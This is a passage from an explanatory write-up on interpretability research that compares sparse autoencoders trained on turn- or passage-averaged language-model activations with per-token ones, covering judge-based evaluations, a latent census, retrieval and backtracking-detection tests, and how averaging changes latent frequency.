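and train an ordinary SAE to reconstruct x̄. They used layer 19 of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, and about 1.6 million assistant turns from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations. The SAE has 32,768 latents, of which an average of 128 are active per turn. For comparison, they trained a per-token SAE of the same size on the 266 million tokens in these turns.

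Der and colleagues compare averaging to a low-pass filter, which keeps the slow changes in a signal and removes the fast ones. In a turn of 200 tokens, for example, every activation might contain a direction for the tone of the text, with strength 1, and a direction for the current word, with strength 5. If all the directions are perpendicular and no word repeats, averaging leaves the tone at strength 1 but reduces each word to 5/200 = 0.025. The tone is then 40 times as strong as any word, so an SAE with few active latents will represent the tone first.

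Real words repeat, so some survive averaging. A comma that makes up 5% of the tokens would keep a strength of 0.25. Averaging also removes some features that depend on context. A token's distance from the start of its sentence changes from token to token, but the average distance is much the same in every long turn, so the SAE's constant vector can account for it. The position latents that are prominent among ordinary dense latents would therefore mostly disappear.

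Averages are also quite unlike the activations they come from. The turn-averaged SAE's squared error, as a fraction of its input's squared length, is 0.10 on averages but 1.80 on single tokens. An SAE that always returned zero would have an error of 1. The per-token SAE has an error of 0.16 on tokens and 0.36 on averages.

### A wrong answer to a number puzzle

In one conversation, the user asks for the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The assistant answers 95, but the correct answer is 88. The most active latents in the turn-averaged SAE include one described as "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles" and one for confidently stated numerical errors. The per-token SAE has active latents for digits and arithmetic, but Der and colleagues found none for the mistake.

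An incorrect answer is a good example of an abstract property, because no particular word signals it. But the latent's strongest examples are all wrong answers to almost the same puzzle. The latent may therefore be responding to this type of puzzle rather than to the error, if the chatbots in the data usually got it wrong. Running the SAE on the same turn with 88 as the answer would help settle this. The other latent has slightly more varied examples, including the claim that 119 is the largest prime number below 100.

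Der and colleagues also trained a nested SAE, in which half of the latents have to reconstruct the turn's average and all the latents together have to reconstruct each token. It has a latent for wrong answers that covers word puzzles as well as numbers, which makes a general feature for errors more plausible. The researchers picked all of these examples by hand to illustrate the contrast.

### Describing a turn and recognising it

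Der and colleagues ran a broader comparison on 2,000 turns that were not in the SAEs' training data. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, received the descriptions of the latents active in a turn and had to pick that turn from ten candidates. In a separate test, it received a summary of the turn and two lists of descriptions, and chose the list that described the turn more completely. The summary had 24 fields, such as topic, tone, intent and certainty.

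The per-token SAE activates far more latents over a turn than the turn-averaged one, so the researchers kept its top 128, ranked either by highest activation or by total activation:

| Latents | Right turn picked out of ten | Comparisons won, all opponents | Similarity to the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 73.9% | 87.9% | 0.663 |
| Per-token, by highest activation | 95.0% | 67.0% | 0.617 |
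| Per-token, by total activation | 87.0% | 60.2% | 0.647 |
| Nested, by total activation | 70.6% | 31.5% | 0.658 |

The turn-averaged latents won 79.7% of direct comparisons with the per-token latents ranked by highest activation. Anthropic's short summary of the work gives the figure as 77%.

One possible explanation for the results is that the turn-averaged latents are active in more turns. A latent active in 1% of turns rules out 99% of the wrong candidates, while one active in 20% rules out only 80%. Ranking by highest activation favours latents for rare words and phrases, which identify a turn well but give little information about its tone or purpose. However, vaguer descriptions would produce the same pattern even if the latents were equally rare.

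The method also seems to work on much longer texts. Der and colleagues averaged whole documents of about 27,000 and 30,000 tokens, roughly 150 times the length of a typical training turn. For a financial report, the turn-averaged SAE had an active latent for macroeconomics, which the per-token SAE missed. But these two documents were chosen from about 50, and one of the active latents for the other document, a paper on drawing realistic grass, was about video game tips and lore.

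### How much depends on the judge

The preference for turn-averaged latents varies with the judge and its instructions. When the researchers wrote the beginning of Sonnet's answer, a common way to get replies in a fixed format, Sonnet preferred the turn-averaged latents over the per-token ones only 50.6% of the time. Without the prepared beginning, it preferred them 74.8% of the time in the same set of tests. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 preferred them 84.4% of the time with the prepared beginning and 67.8% without it. Der and colleagues conclude that Sonnet is unreliable when they start its answer, which is reasonable because the turn-averaged latents won in the other three versions, though the size of their advantage varied considerably.

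The last column of the table measures how close each field of the summary is to the most similar latent descriptions, using vectors that represent their meaning instead of a judge. Turn-averaged latents still come first, but their lead over per-token latents ranked by total activation is small. The nested SAE comes second on this measure, although it lost more than two thirds of its judged comparisons.

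A language model also wrote all the descriptions, using whole turns for the turn-averaged latents and text with individual tokens highlighted for the others. A description based on whole turns will naturally resemble a summary of a turn. The nested SAE suggests that this difference matters. About 99% of its top latents belonged to the half trained on averages, but their descriptions, which were based on highlighted tokens, did badly with the judge. Having only half as many latents for averages could also explain some of the poor result.

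### Three training targets for passages

*Beyond Token Scale* applies averaging to ordinary text and also varies what the SAE has to reconstruct. The researchers trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, using a billion tokens from the Pile. They cut each document into pairs of neighbouring passages, or chunks, of 32 to 512 tokens, and ran the model on each chunk separately. An average of 128 latents are active per chunk. The three designs are:

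| SAE | Input | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-Chunk | average of chunk A | average of chunk A |
| Cross-Chunk | average of chunk A | average of its neighbour, chunk B |
| Joint-Chunk | average of chunk A | A from all the latents, and B from the first half of them |

(Another design, in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026), uses one sparse code for each step of a reasoning trace.)

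Suppose the average of chunk A is t + a and the average of chunk B is t + b, where t is their common subject and a and b are unrelated details of wording. If Mean-Chunk reconstructs only t for chunk A, its squared error is ‖a‖², and representing the wording as well would reduce this error. Cross-Chunk's output is compared with chunk B's average, so its error is ‖b‖² if it reconstructs only t. Including a would raise that error to ‖a‖² + ‖b‖², so training penalizes passing on details specific to one chunk.

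This rewards anything that neighbouring chunks have in common, which includes an article's language, markup and citation style as well as its subject. A latent that persists across chunks can therefore still represent a surface property of the text.

### A census of 1,000 latents

To estimate how many latents represent abstract concepts, the researchers drew 1,000 latents at random from each SAE. For each one, they gave a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, ten passages from different documents that strongly activated the latent, without identifying the SAE it came from. A latent counted as high-level if at least six passages shared a concept or function and no simple rule about words, phrases, punctuation or formatting could explain the pattern.

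The pass rate was 34.8% for Mean-Chunk latents, 17.2% for those of an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, and 16.8% for those of a Temporal SAE. With samples of 1,000, chance could shift these figures by only about three percentage points, so sampling error doesn't explain the difference. Drawing latents at random is also clearly better than picking good examples by hand.

The conditions may still favour the chunk-level SAEs. The model read complete 128-token passages without activation values, so apparently nothing showed it where a token-level latent was active. A latent for expressions of doubt might respond to a different phrase in each passage, and a reader who sees only ten passages could easily miss the connection. A latent that responds to the average of a passage doesn't have this disadvantage.

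The census doesn't weight latents by frequency, so it doesn't show that high-level latents account for a larger share of the SAE's activity or that their concepts are common in text.

### Finding related passages and backtracking

The researchers also tested whether the SAEs could match passages that share few words. For each chunk, they ranked 749 candidates by how similar their latents were to the chunk's. One candidate came from the same document but shared very little vocabulary with the chunk, and the other 748 had the same length but came from other documents. Cross-Chunk ranked the right candidate in the top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the Temporal SAE, the best token-level method. Random guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time.

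So a few active latents can capture a connection that word matching would miss. But the comparison gives Cross-Chunk an advantage, because it was trained to predict one part of a document from another. The 64.1% is just as important for the question of rarity, because it shows that the average activity of token-level latents over a passage already contains much of this information.

The test for reasoning used passages that DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote about five relations, including planning and backtracking. For each relation, the researchers chose one latent from every SAE and set a threshold that at most 5% of unrelated documents exceeded. DeepSeek then rewrote each test passage in two ways. One version kept the reasoning but removed the cue words. For example, it might describe someone finding a road blocked and trying another route, without using the word "wait". The other version kept the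 cue words but removed the reasoning.

Mean-Chunk's latent detected 66% of the backtracking passages that contained no cue words. Both token-level latents detected under 5%, no more than their allowed false-positive rate on unrelated documents. Mean-Chunk's latent must therefore use something other than the usual cues. This result is stronger than what Ma and colleagues found for token-level latents, but it concerns only one relation.

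However, the rewriting put the token-level SAEs at a greater disadvantage than Mean-Chunk. It removed a general list of cues and the words that had strongly activated the token-level SAEs' latents in the original passages, but not the words that most affected Mean-Chunk. On the original passages, where the cues could help, the Temporal SAE was best at detecting reasoning across the five relations.

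The combined score for reasoning is also less impressive than the result for backtracking. This score averages the detection rate on passages without cues and the rejection rate on passages with only cues, so a latent that is never active would score 50%. BatchTopK scored 46.6% and the Temporal SAE 25.9%. Three versions of Joint-Chunk scored between 59.2% and 64.0%, which is better than chance but far from reliable.

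### How averaging changes activation frequency

With 128 active latents out of 65,536, the average latent has a frequency of 1 in 512, or 0.2%, in both the token-level and the chunk-level SAEs. But the first figure is a share of tokens, and the second is a share of passages. For passages of equal length, the two are related by

share of passages = share of tokens / share of tokens within those passages

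where "those passages" are the ones with at least one activation. Take a property that applies to 1 in 512 tokens, in passages of 200 tokens:

| The property applies to | Passages that contain it |
|---|---|
| every token of a passage | 0.2% |
| a tenth of the tokens in a passage | 2% |
| one token per passage | 39% |

A property can be rare among tokens but common among passages. A change of plan might occupy only a few tokens of a passage, while a formal tone applies to all of them. If each occurs in 10% of passages, a perfect passage-level latent for either would fire on 10% of passages, but a perfect token-level latent for the change of plan would fire on far fewer tokens than one for the formal tone.

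A chunk-level latent also isn't necessarily active in every passage that contains its property. For a 200-token passage, a token-level SAE can use about 25,600 activations, while a chunk-level SAE can use about 128. The average contains a trace of every feature that was active anywhere in the passage, but most are too weak to be among the 128. Concepts that persist across a passage are more likely to be included, so they look more frequent, relative to words, than they would if counted by token.

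Der and colleagues took poetic and plain answers from earlier research and ranked latents by how much more active they were on the poetic ones. Eight of the top ten turn-averaged latents had a density above 10%, even though the researchers had excluded all latents above 20%. The average for this SAE is 0.4%. They don't define density here, but it is presumably the share of turns in which a latent is active.

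These would be dense latents with a clear meaning that doesn't depend on particular words. But the density figures probably include many faint activations. Another latent, for explaining technical ideas by analogy to a toy box, has a density of 8.3%, and it is hard to believe that one chatbot answer in 12 contains such an analogy.

*Beyond Token Scale* reports how evenly total activation is spread over the latents, where 100% would mean that every latent in use has an equal share. Cross-Chunk scored 32.5%, more than five times the score of the token-level BatchTopK SAE, so its activation is much less concentrated in a small group of latents. This suggests that Cross-Chunk depends less on very frequent latents, although the difference could also come from how strongly latents activate.

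### Dense per token or sparse per passage

Even a reliable chunk-level latent reveals little about the individual tokens. In a passage of 200 tokens, all of these patterns give a concept the same average strength of 0.1:

| Strength on each token where it is present | Tokens where it is present | Share of the passage |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 20 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 200 | 100% |

If the last pattern is typical, token-level SAEs may miss concepts that are present throughout a passage, because each activation contains so little of them. Adding up token-level latents would not recover such a concept if it was below the threshold on every token. Averaging the activations first would preserve the concept while weakening the signals from individual words. If the first pattern is typical, the concept is rare on tokens, and the chunk-level SAE has only picked up a strong local signal.

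It is also possible that no token represents the concept. Passages about volcanoes contain words such as "lava", "ash" and "eruption", so their averages will resemble each other even if the model has only separate features for these words. A chunk-level latent could then represent volcanoes although the model has no single feature for them. Training the same SAE on averages of the model's word embeddings, which do not depend on context, would show how often word choice alone produces such latents. Neither study reports this test.

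The nested SAE offers some evidence that turn-level concepts appear on individual tokens. When Der and colleagues ran it on one token at a time, about 99% of the most active latents in a turn came from the half trained on averages. A latent can rank among the most active by being active on many tokens or by being very strong on a few, so this doesn't show how often these latents are active.

Steering doesn't resolve the question either. In *Beyond Token Scale*, a language model judged that adding a Mean-Chunk latent's direction at every token moved the steered model's writing towards the latent's description more effectively than steering with the other SAEs' latents did. This shows that the direction can influence what the model writes, but not where the model would normally use it, because the researchers added it everywhere.

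These SAEs have 128 active latents per passage, so at most 1,280 latents can be active in more than 10% of a corpus's passages. The census implies that Mean-Chunk has about 22,800 high-level latents, so at least 94% of them must be active in fewer than 10% of passages. The researchers fixed the number of active latents in advance, so this doesn't tell us how often the model itself uses abstract features. It does show that an SAE can represent thousands of abstract concepts without making many of them dense, provided that each activation can stand for a whole passage.
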